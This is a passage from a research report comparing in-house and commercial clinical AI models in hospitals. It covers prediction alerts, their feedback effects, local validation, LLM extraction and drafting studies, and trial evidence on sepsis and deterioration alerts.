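| Sensitivity | 53% | 36% |
| AUROC of the alert | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The alert has prevented 150 deteriorations, but every measure of its accuracy has got worse, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy might switch it off.

Retraining can do more harm. In the new records, patients like those the model flagged deteriorate only 15% of the time, because staff gave them extra attention after the alerts. The records don't include what would have happened without the alerts, so the retrained model will predict a risk of about 15%. If the hospital sends alerts at a predicted risk of 20%, the model will no longer flag these patients. Staff will stop giving them extra attention, and their risk will go back to 30%.

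Ordinary care can mislead a model in the same way. Futoma and colleagues cite a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it, because doctors treated them more intensively. A model trained on those records would predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would send high-risk patients home.

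Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, an alert may prompt a clinician to give antibiotics or make an emergency call, which is then counted as the outcome the model predicted. These effects can influence both in-house models and vendor models retrained on local records. A vendor model with fixed parameters can't learn from its own effects on care, but they will still change its measured accuracy.

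Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks of continual updating but didn't measure them. A hospital could limit the damage by recording which patients triggered alerts and what staff did next. Withholding alerts from a random sample of patients would give cleaner data, but it is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts work.

### Recurring local validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterward. The hospital would first run the model on past records. It would then run the model silently, recording predictions without showing them to staff, and compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. It could fine-tune the model on data from this silent period before switching it on.

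External validation is weak evidence that a model will work at a new hospital. Researchers usually choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Van Calster and colleagues argue that one good result can't settle whether a model works elsewhere. Youssef and colleagues would ask how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, when the three places deliver care so differently.

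The proposal applies to vendor models as much as to in-house ones, and it addresses the right question for a hospital choosing between them. It is less convincing as a replacement for external validation. Local tests can't show which patterns would break after a merger or a change of software, and the feedback problem described above will affect repeated tests once alerts are live. Testing during the silent period, before alerts go live, gives the cleanest result, but it can be done only once.

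Small hospitals may also have too few patients to detect quickly that a model has become less accurate. Suppose a hospital checks its model every three months on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom deteriorate. An AUROC of 0.80 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92, so the hospital could not reliably detect a real fall of 0.05. It would need to combine several years of results, by which time the model may have drifted again, or rely on tests from larger hospitals with similar patients.

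## Does the answer change for reading, summarising and writing?

Local training seems to matter less for reading and writing than for prediction. Open-weight models that no hospital has trained are about as good as commercial models at finding facts in notes and reports. Training on local records helps most when the right answer depends on a hospital's own rules, as it does in billing. Nobody appears to have compared a hospital's own model with a commercial one at writing summaries or drafting reports for the same patients.

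A prediction model learns from recorded outcomes, such as whether a patient returned within 30 days. Summaries have no single correct answer to learn from, because two good doctors will summarise the same stay differently. A hospital that wants to train a model on good summaries therefore has to pay clinicians to write or grade them. The model also gains little from training on a million other notes from the same hospital, because the information it needs is already in the prompt, and a diagnosis of diabetes means the same thing in Brussels as in Boston.

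Drafting radiology reports is a partial exception, because a model can learn from a hospital's archive of images and the reports its radiologists wrote about them. But each report reflects one radiologist's wording and judgement, including any mistakes, so a draft can match it closely and still be wrong.

### Finding facts without local training

Studies of fact extraction usually report the F1 score. It combines precision (another name for PPV) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

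F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a low value of either part pulls it down.

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 380 notes from MIMIC and the NIH's hospital in Maryland, without fine-tuning them for the task. For each note, the models had to identify which of 29 conditions the patient had, such as diabetes or heart failure. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.725, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.722 and GPT-4o 0.707, which is a tie because their intervals overlap.

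The models made different kinds of mistakes, though. Llama found 76% of the conditions, and 70% of its findings were correct. GPT-4 found 61%, but 83% of its findings were correct. A hospital looking for every patient who might suit a clinical trial would prefer Llama, and one filling a registry that nobody will check would prefer GPT-4.

The commercial models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. The reference answers are also imperfect, because a medical student labelled one hospital's notes, a first-year radiology resident labelled the other's, and a senior radiologist checked only some of them.

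Studies in other languages had similar results. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested 15 open-weight models on reports about several diseases and found that they came close to expert annotators without fine-tuning. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested 17 commercial and open-weight models on German lists of diagnoses. Both kinds agreed substantially with experts and were up to 78.5% accurate.

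Zero-shot models did poorly on the same index at NYU, where the labels came from diagnosis codes instead of experts. The German models had an easier input, a list instead of a note, but the contrast also suggests that local training helped Lang1 partly by fitting it to NYU's coding practices.

Models do worse when a fact needs interpretation. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* found that, on 300 German cancer imaging reports, locally hosted models were no worse than people at recording which organs had metastases but worse at classifying how the cancer had responded to treatment. The accuracy of commercial models also varies with the type of item. In *Large Language Model Performance in Structured Data Extraction*, Černý, Májovský and colleagues tested them on neurosurgical records that were not in English. GPT-4.1 did best, at 87.6% overall, but accuracy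 ranged from as much as 95% on yes-or-no items to about 75% on multiple-choice ones.

### What fine-tuning adds

Three studies compared fine-tuned open-weight models with prompted commercial ones on imaging reports. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested the models at Emory University in Atlanta on sorting bleeding inside the skull into four types by age. *From zero-shot to fine-tuning* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them at three hospitals in Hangzhou, China, on finding errors in ultrasound reports. *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* (Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested them at University Hospital Essen in Germany on assigning billing codes.

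| F1 score | Test reports | Fine-tuned open-weight model | Best commercial model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bleeding, Emory | 100 | 0.845 | 0.850 (GPT-4o) |
| Report errors, Hangzhou | 300 | 0.739 | 0.727 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Billing codes, Essen | 500 | 0.703 | 0.582 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Billing codes without surcharges, Essen | 350 | 0.742 | 0.895 (GPT-5) |

The Emory model, Gemma-3-12B, scored 0.667 before fine-tuning. About three-quarters of its gain came from subacute bleeding, which appears in only five test reports. The number of reports with all four labels right is a more reliable measure. It rose from 66 to 85 out of 100 with fine-tuning, compared with 86 for GPT-4o.

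The tie with GPT-4o is unsurprising, because GPT-4o had labelled the 2,000 real reports that Gemma trained on. A model trained to copy another model's answers rarely does much better than the original. The method still gives a hospital a private model for a task it would otherwise pay a supplier to do, and that model won't change when the supplier updates its product. The method also depended on real reports. When Mansuri and colleagues trained Gemma on 2,000 synthetic reports generated by GPT-4o, it scored 0.645, slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. They did not test whether real reports from another hospital would have worked as well as Emory's.

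In Hangzhou, adding seven example reports to the prompt raised Gemini's score from 0.656 to 0.727, close to the 0.739 that Qwen3-14B scored after training on 1,050 reports. Experienced radiologists scored 0.764. The test probably favoured Qwen, because the same three radiologists had inserted the errors in both the training and the test reports, and the model could learn their habits. Errors are also much rarer in real reports than in the test. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a study of left-right mix-ups in which performance fell sharply between balanced artificial tests and real data, where about 1% of reports contained such errors.

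### Billing codes depend on the hospital

The Essen study gives the clearest case for local training. The hospital had 499,601 radiology reports for privately insured patients, with the codes its staff had billed under Germany's fee schedule. Arzideh and colleagues fine-tuned MediPhi, an open-weight Microsoft model with 4 billion parameters. On 500 varied reports, the fine-tuned model scored at least 0.12 higher than every prompted model.

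Many of those codes were surcharges that staff add under Essen's own rules, and the report's text doesn't indicate them. When the researchers removed the surcharge codes and the 150 reports that surcharges dominated, GPT-5's score rose from 0.581 to 0.895, easily passing the local model. So GPT-5 was better than the local model at working out from the text what the radiologists had done, but worse at working out what Essen charges for it. Insurance denial at NYU was a similar case.

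The local model's score of 0.742 on the reduced sample is probably too low. It found 87% of the correct codes, close to GPT-5's 91%, but only 65% of the codes it gave counted as correct, likely because it kept adding surcharges, as it had learned to do, after the researchers had deleted them from the answer key.

The local model's win on the full sample also depends on the measure. It returned exactly the right set of codes for 36% of reports, compared with 40% for GPT-5. If staff have to correct every report that contains a mistake, GPT-5 would leave them slightly fewer to correct.

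### Northwestern's drafted X-ray reports

Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, trained its own model to draft reports for all plain X-rays. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which is small by current standards. One part, with 86 million parameters, takes the new X-ray side by side with an earlier one and converts them into numbers. A language model with 125 million parameters turns these numbers into a report. Its prompt includes the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name, which presumably lets the draft follow that radiologist's style. The draft is ready in about three seconds, and the radiologist edits it in the usual software.

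The study compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with a draft from the model, between November 2023 and April 2024, with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using it. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the model got no faster over the same period.

The headline saving of 29 seconds per X-ray is uncertain, with a margin of error from 8 to 51 seconds. It may also be too high, because the paper reports a total saving of just over 63 hours, or about 19 seconds per X-ray. Radiologists chose when to use a draft, and they may have done so more often for straightforward images.

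Report quality did not measurably change when radiologists started from drafts. Other radiologists rated 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy or wording. Radiologists later added corrections or other addenda to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones, but addenda are so rare that this comparison could miss any increase smaller than a doubling. The drafts needed a lot of editing, with radiologists typically making 31 word changes per 100 words of draft on chest X-rays and 63 on others.

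Huang and colleagues compared their system with published results for commercial tools that detect a collapsed lung, but they did not test a commercial drafting product. Their system ran silently on 97,651 X-rays, searching its own drafts for unexpected collapses that needed urgent action. It raised 78 alerts and caught 24 of the 33 cases that met its criteria, a sensitivity of 73%. Published figures for commercial detectors are 63% to 90% sensitivity and 98% to 100% specificity.

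Those ranges are too wide to say which is better. At 98% specificity, a detector would have raised nearly 2,000 false alarms on Northwestern's images, but at 100% it would have raised none. The commercial tools were also tested on different patients, and they look for any collapsed lung, including those staff already know about.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023) compared an earlier Northwestern model with the hospital's own radiologists and an outside service of remote radiologists, not commercial AI. Emergency physicians rated reports on 500 chest X-rays. They found the model's reports about as accurate as those of the hospital's radiologists and better written than those of the remote radiologists.

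### Running Qwen in a Brussels hospital

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, hosts an existing model rather than training its own. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the hospital runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from China, on its own server and inside its Epic record system. Patient data stay in the hospital, but the model was not trained on them. It gets its local information from the prompt, which contains the patient's medicines, allergies and chronic conditions, along with up to 20 documents from the hospital's record. The system can also fetch letters from other Brussels hospitals, the hospital's own procedures and medical literature.

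In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen of them used it daily and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, about 15 each, and 561 of them used it at least weekly. They mostly looked up specific information (37% of conversations) or asked for summaries (27%), and they asked for help with clinical decisions in 11%.

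These figures measure only use. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time saved or clinical outcomes, and they did not compare Qwen with a commercial model. After the full launch, users rated fewer than 1% of the answers, 90 positively and 100 negatively, too few to show how often the assistant was right.

Other hospitals have taken the same approach. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff who use a locally hosted model at Magdeburg's university hospital in Germany. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) measured accuracy and found that several open-weight models could answer questions about long Finnish records without sending data off-site. The models still made some clinically significant errors, so the study recommends them only as an aid to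 clinicians.

### What current models leave out

The best models rarely invent facts about a patient, but they leave many out. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRIE, a test built from the records of 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. It has 508 questions of the kind a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and reference answers, and physicians checked them. The main score is fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

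When given as many recent notes as would fit in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled 78% of the facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73% and GPT 5.4 72%. Three open-weight models recalled about 74%. One of them, Qwen 3.5 27B, has 27 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as the model in Brussels. A hospital that hosts such a model instead of renting a commercial one loses little accuracy on this task, though commercial models newer than those tested may be more accurate.

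In a sample of answers, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the facts that models stated. Omissions were much more common than unsupported facts, especially when the answer was spread over several notes. The Brussels pilot received six complaints about omissions and one about an invented fact, which turned out to be true but undocumented. BRIE's scores may overstate the omission rate, because physicians can reasonably disagree about what belongs in an answer. Cahoon and colleagues found that scoring against a single reference answer made the models look worse than they were.

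How a system searches the record can matter more than which model it uses. Dense retrieval, for example, converts the question and each passage of the record into lists of numbers, then gives the model the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. This raised recall from 43% to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap commercial model. For stronger models, dense retrieval did about as well as filling the prompt with recent notes and used 69% less text on average.

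The Brussels system caps the hospital documents in each prompt at 50,000 characters, or roughly 12,000 tokens. In BRIE, the oldest fact needed for a typical answer was about 38,000 tokens back in the record. A hospital with long records could therefore gain more from improving its search than from training or changing the model.

### Giving a commercial model the hospital's own documents

A hospital can also use a commercial model unchanged and supply local protocols and records when someone asks a question. Sheba Medical Center in Israel announced such a partnership with OpenAI in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026), staff will get answers that cite published studies and guidelines, and Sheba will then add its own protocols and policies. OpenAI will not train its models on Sheba's data. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Mount Sinai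 in New York are doing something similar with OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers clinicians' questions from medical literature. The article reports plans and gives no evidence that local documents improve the answers.

The Essen study provides some indirect evidence. On the sample without surcharges, GPT-5 scored 0.068 without code definitions or examples, and 0.895 when the prompt included the official definitions and two worked examples. Written rules can therefore replace much of the training, at least when they are complete and fit in a prompt. But those definitions were national, and Arzideh and colleagues don't describe giving GPT-5 Essen's surcharge rules. Doing so would have tested Sheba's approach directly and might have closed much of the gap on the full sample.

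A model with access to the right documents may still apply them poorly. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI agent systems tools to search MIMIC-IV records and a fixed set of clinical policies. The systems answered 750 audit questions, such as whether staff had followed a protocol, with yes, no, or a statement that the record lacked the data or was medically ambiguous. Their accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and fell by 5 to 15 points when the researchers counted only answers reached without a prohibited shortcut. All 16 were too ready to give a firm answer when the record couldn't support one.

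The policies in that benchmark were mostly national or international standards, and a hospital's own documents are often in worse condition. Saint-Luc's procedures were mainly complicated PDF and Word files in French, and the hospital's software lost many of the tables and images when extracting the text. Griot and colleagues considered the collection incomplete and of secondary use in patient care, so they put little work into it. A commercial model connected to these files would have the same gaps.

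## Do more accurate models lead to better care?

A more accurate model improves care only if it gives staff information they don't already have, early enough for them to use it. Care has improved at some hospitals after they switched on an in-house alert, and at others after they switched on a vendor's, including Epic's first sepsis model, which ranked patients by risk poorly in several independent tests. No trial appears to have randomised patients or wards between an in-house model and a commercial one, so nobody knows whether the in-house models' higher AUROC makes any difference to patients.

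### From a score to an outcome

An alert can fail in several ways. Staff may already be treating the patient, as probably happened in Houston, where Epic's first sepsis model gave a median warning of zero minutes. Staff may also have stopped paying attention to alerts. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) cites a study of an automated version of NEWS, the British points score. Ward nurses largely ignored it, and neither deaths nor intensive-care admissions changed. Even a prompt response won't help a patient whose illness no treatment can reverse.

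Suppose 1,000 ward patients are about to deteriorate, and treating them earlier than usual saves one life for every 15 treated. Staff act on 60% of the alerts that contain new information, except in the last column, where they act on 90%.

| | Original model | Catches more patients | Catches more, but staff already knew about the extra ones | Original model, better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
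| Patients caught | 500 | 600 | 600 | 500 |
| Caught before staff know | 250 | 300 | 250 | 250 |
| Treated earlier | 150 | 180 | 150 | 225 |
| Lives saved | 10 | 12 | 10 | 15 |

Catching 60% of patients instead of 50%, with no extra false alarms, would be a large technical improvement. In this example, it saves two more lives or none, depending on who the extra patients are, while the better response saves five. But accuracy also affects the response, because staff are more likely to act on a model that seldom raises false alarms.

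How early an alert has to come depends on the treatment. Edelson and colleagues cite evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. By that standard, eCART's median warning time of 11 hours at Yale looks far more useful than the Epic index's one hour. But those times run from the alert to the event, and a nurse may have been worried about the patient long before the alert.

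Most studies of these models measure only accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies measured changes in care or patient outcomes. The next table lists the main studies of sepsis and deterioration alerts that measured either, with the weaker designs first.

| Alert | Who built it | Design | Main result |
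|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | UC San Diego, partly on another hospital's records | Before and after | Sepsis mortality 1.9 points below forecast |
| eCART | AgileMD | Before and after | Fewer deaths, including among patients with no alert |
| TREWS | Johns Hopkins, later a company | Prompt against late responses | Mortality 3.3 points lower after a prompt response |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Kaiser Permanente | Staggered rollout | 16% lower risk of death after an alert |
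| Deterioration Index | Epic | Regression discontinuity | 10.4 points fewer emergencies and transfers |
| Septic-shock alert | Children's Hospital Colorado and the University of Colorado | Randomised rollout | No detectable effect |
| CONCERN | Researchers, on the trial sites' records | Randomised wards | 36% lower hazard of death |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | Epic | Randomised patients | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner |

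### Before and after

UC San Diego switched on COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, in two emergency departments in December 2022. The model isn't purely local, because its developers also used records from Emory University, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*. When a patient's data look unlike anything in its training set, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" instead of raising an alert. Nurses received fewer than two alerts each a month, and they answered more than half by saying they would tell a doctor immediately.

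*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 patients with sepsis in the five months after the model's launch with 5,065 in the two years before. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. The rate forecast from the earlier period was 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), allowing for trends, seasons and how ill the patients were.

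Much of the apparent benefit depends on that forecast. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the actual fall was 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. The fall relative to the forecast was significant at one hospital but not at the other.

The number of sepsis deaths didn't fall either, staying at about 0.75 a day while sepsis cases rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which depends on what clinicians order, so an alert that led staff to treat more mild cases would lower the death rate without saving anyone. But the rise in cases may have been seasonal, since the later period fell mostly in winter, and a standard organ failure score was the same at the start of sepsis in both periods, which suggests the cases weren't milder. The clearest improvement was in treatment, with patients receiving the full set of recommended sepsis care in 53.4% of cases,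 against a forecast of 48.4%.

The eCART study, by Winslow and colleagues, had a similar weakness. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes how they ran the model silently for ten months, introduced it over two, and then used it for ten. Deaths fell among patients whose scores crossed the alert thresholds, but also among those whose scores never did. Staff training may have helped everyone, or mortality may have been falling anyway. Escobar mentions a study of 292 Australian hospitals where deaths were already falling before they introduced a rapid-response system.

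The main reports on Duke's Sepsis Watch lack even this kind of evidence. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* explains that the model learned from 42,000 hospital stays and updates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe how Duke put it into use in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits the model with improving treatment, but the rates it quotes are from before the launch. In January 2024, Boussina and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported Sepsis Watch's effect on patients.

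### Prompt and late responses

TREWS is a sepsis alert that began at Johns Hopkins University and became a commercial product. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, another systematic review, describes an analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

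Every patient in that analysis had the alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones and doesn't show what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians probably confirm an alert quickly when a patient has typical signs of sepsis and hesitate when the signs are unclear. Patients with unclear signs might die more often no matter how quickly clinicians respond. The statistical adjustment can correct for this only to the extent that these differences between patients were recorded.

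### Kaiser Permanente's staggered rollout

Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor has the strongest non-randomised evidence of any in-house model in this report. The model, a logistic regression, predicts death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. Kaiser built it using data from 649,418 of its own hospital stays in Northern California, and it runs inside Epic's record system. Its accuracy is unremarkable, with an AUROC of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 49% at the alert threshold.

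The response to an alert is much more unusual. Nurses working remotely review each flagged patient's record and call a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who has no regular patients. That nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician. Ward staff never see the score. The model raises about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar compared 15,487 stays in which a patient crossed the threshold at a hospital running the programme with 28,462 at hospitals that weren't yet running it. In the first group, 15.8% died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% interval, 10% to 22%), which works out at about three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients. Survivors also went home sooner, after 6.5 days on average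 instead of 7.2.

A staggered rollout is better than a single before-and-after comparison because some hospitals have the alert while others do not yet, which lets researchers estimate the background trend. Mortality after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals. Unlike in the eCART study, mortality changed little among patients who never crossed the alert threshold (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02).

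However, Escobar found no consistent change in monitoring or treatment that could explain the lower mortality, and he couldn't rule out a general change in hospital culture. Kaiser's managers had also chosen the rollout order of 16 of the 19 hospitals for practical reasons. Kaiser Permanente (2020) gives part of the credit for the result to workflow and cooperation between nurses and doctors.

### Patients just above and below the cut-off

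Stanford's study of the Epic Deterioration Index used a cleverer design, called regression discontinuity. The alert went off when a patient's score reached 65. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. If outcomes change sharply at 65, the alert is the most likely cause.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of the alert's cut-off of 65. They fitted a line to the outcomes on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two lines at 65. Patients just above the cut-off were 10.4 percentage points less likely to have a rapid-response call, a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care. Age and other illnesses did not jump at 65,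 and neither did outcomes on the same wards before Stanford introduced the alert.

The design is convincing, but the estimate is imprecise. Its interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the cut-off. Some of the fall may also not reflect better health. After each alert, the patient's nurse and doctor were supposed to meet and work through a checklist, which could replace a rapid-response call without making the patient any better. Transfers to intensive care fell by 7.5 points, but that interval includes zero, and deaths hardly changed.

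Even so, this is a fair example of a mediocre model that may have helped. In Stanford's own validation, the index caught about 20% of deteriorations at this cut-off, and about 20% of its alerts were correct. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the project's protocol, treats the model, the alert's delivery and the team's response as one system. The study therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the prediction and how much came from getting a nurse and a doctor to talk.

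### Randomised trials

The best evidence for a vendor model comes from MetroHealth in Cleveland. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, reports a test of Epic's first sepsis model there from August to December 2019. The researchers randomised patients arriving at one emergency department. Doctors and pharmacists could see the alert for 285 patients in the final analysis, while the software recorded it without showing it to them for the other 313, as ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes.

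The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 without it. Over 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the group without the alert. Both groups came to the same department in the same months, so a background trend or a general campaign can't explain the differences.

This is the same model that did poorly at Michigan, though it may have ranked MetroHealth's patients better. The trial also tested the alert together with the call to the pharmacist, and the call may have mattered more. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic says MetroHealth ended the trial early because the workflow was so effective. Trials that stop early after good results tend to exaggerate them, because a lucky run makes stopping more likely. Epic also mentions customers who reported a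 20.6% fall in sepsis mortality, but without a study design that figure is weak evidence.

A more accurate model may have little left to improve where staff already treat sepsis quickly, as they did in a Thai trial. The trial's model had an AUROC of 0.93, and the share of patients with sepsis who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. But the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46.

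The largest trial, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), tested a model that uses nurses' record-keeping to estimate how worried they are about a patient. Nurses tend to write more and check more often when a patient seems to be getting worse, even if the vital signs look normal. The researchers trained the model at one of two US health systems and validated it at the other, so it was in-house for only one of them. They then randomised 74 wards and intensive-care units at four hospitals, and staff on half of them saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name.

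Across 60,893 hospital stays, the hazard of death was 36% lower with the icon (interval 22% to 47%), and stays were about 9% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, as would be expected if staff acted sooner.

That effect on deaths is surprisingly large, and the way the researchers counted may have inflated it. They followed each patient only to the first bad event, so if a patient moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there, they counted a transfer and not a death. The icon made such transfers more common. The researchers also left out patients who had received a do-not-resuscitate order before any event, and the icon could well prompt conversations about those orders. NEJM Journal Watch gives the raw death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided per 250 patients. The adjusted hazard is safer to rely on than these raw rates,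 because the comparison group had 12 intensive-care units and the icon group had nine.

Another in-house alert had no detectable effect. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a trial in four children's emergency departments in Colorado. All four started without the alert and turned it on in random order, which avoids the main weakness of Kaiser's rollout. Among children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% received antibiotics and fluid within an hour with the alert, compared with 38.9% without it.

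The Colorado trial had too few cases of suspected sepsis to rule out a benefit from the alert. There were only 1,331 among about 200,000 visits, and the interval for septic shock runs from roughly half the odds to more than double. Clinicians called the alert valuable and the departments were still using it six months later, so staff approval is a poor guide to whether an alert works. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, an older trial of 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, also found almost no difference in transfers to intensive care (17.8% against 18.2%), but according to Escobar, patients in the alert group went home sooner.

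### In-house against commercial

All of these studies compare having an alert with not having one, or a fast response with a slow one. They don't show which model is better, because the outcomes, the patients and the staff's usual speed all differed. Kaiser's model seems to have saved lives, while Stanford's use of Epic's index had no detectable effect on deaths. But Stanford's interval for deaths ran from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more, which includes Kaiser's estimated reduction of 3.8 points.

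The randomised trials also show no clear link between who built a model and whether it helped. An in-house alert in Colorado had no measurable effect, while a weak vendor model in Cleveland sped up treatment. If a hospital would use two models in exactly the same way, the more accurate one is still the sensible choice. But a hospital that replaces its vendor's alert and reorganises how staff respond to alerts at the same time won't know which change helped. Escobar wrote in 2020 that it was unclear whether newer, "bespoke" models would lead to better outcomes, and nothing published since seems to have settled the question.

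A trial comparing two models directly would have to be very large, because replacing one working alert with another probably changes outcomes less than introducing an alert where there was none. Suppose 16% of flagged patients die with one model and 15% with the other. Researchers would need about 41,000 flagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if they randomised whole wards instead of individual patients. Kaiser's 19 hospitals had about 44,000 flagged patients in three and a half years.

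## Which hospitals can build a model, and how should they compare it with a commercial one?

In-house models are realistic mainly for large health systems, because building and maintaining a model costs about the same whether it serves 10,000 patients a year or 100,000. Many more hospitals can test a model. If a hospital scores the same patients with two models, about 90 patients with the outcome are usually enough to detect a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 560.

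### Who builds and who buys

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of US hospitals about their software. In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Of those, 74% had models from the supplier of their record system, 68% had models from another company, and 55% had developed their own. Many had more than one kind. The mix was similar in 2023, when 54% of hospitals using predictive AI had developed their own models and 24% relied entirely on the supplier of their record system (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

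Taken literally, the 2025 figures mean that about 38% of all US hospitals have built a predictive model. The share with staff who can train one is probably much smaller. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" AI mostly means commercial models that hospitals have modified, for example by writing prompts. A hospital may also count a model as self-developed if a central team built it for the whole health system.

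The next table shows how much more or less likely each kind of hospital was to use predictive AI, and to have developed some of it itself, after adjustment for other hospital characteristics. Critical access hospitals are small, mostly rural hospitals with a special Medicare status.

| Difference in percentage points | Uses predictive AI | Has developed its own, among users |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a multi-hospital system | +24 | +43 |
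| Operating margin in the top fifth | +13 | +15 |
| Over 400 beds, compared with under 100 | +14 | +2 |
| Uses Epic's record system | +21 | −1 |
| Critical access hospital | −8 | −2 |

In the last column, only the first two differences are statistically significant. Hospital size makes little difference after accounting for system membership, which is consistent with central teams building most of the models. Epic's customers are about as likely as other hospitals to develop models, so access to a vendor's models doesn't seem to discourage hospitals from building their own.

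Independent rural hospitals are the least able to build a model. AHA's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) warns that many lack the patients, expertise and money even to adapt someone else's model, let alone build and maintain their own.

### Buyers test less than builders

A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere has more reason to test it locally than one that trained its own, but it is less likely to do so. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Hospitals that developed models were more likely to have made these checks, probably because building and testing take similar skills.

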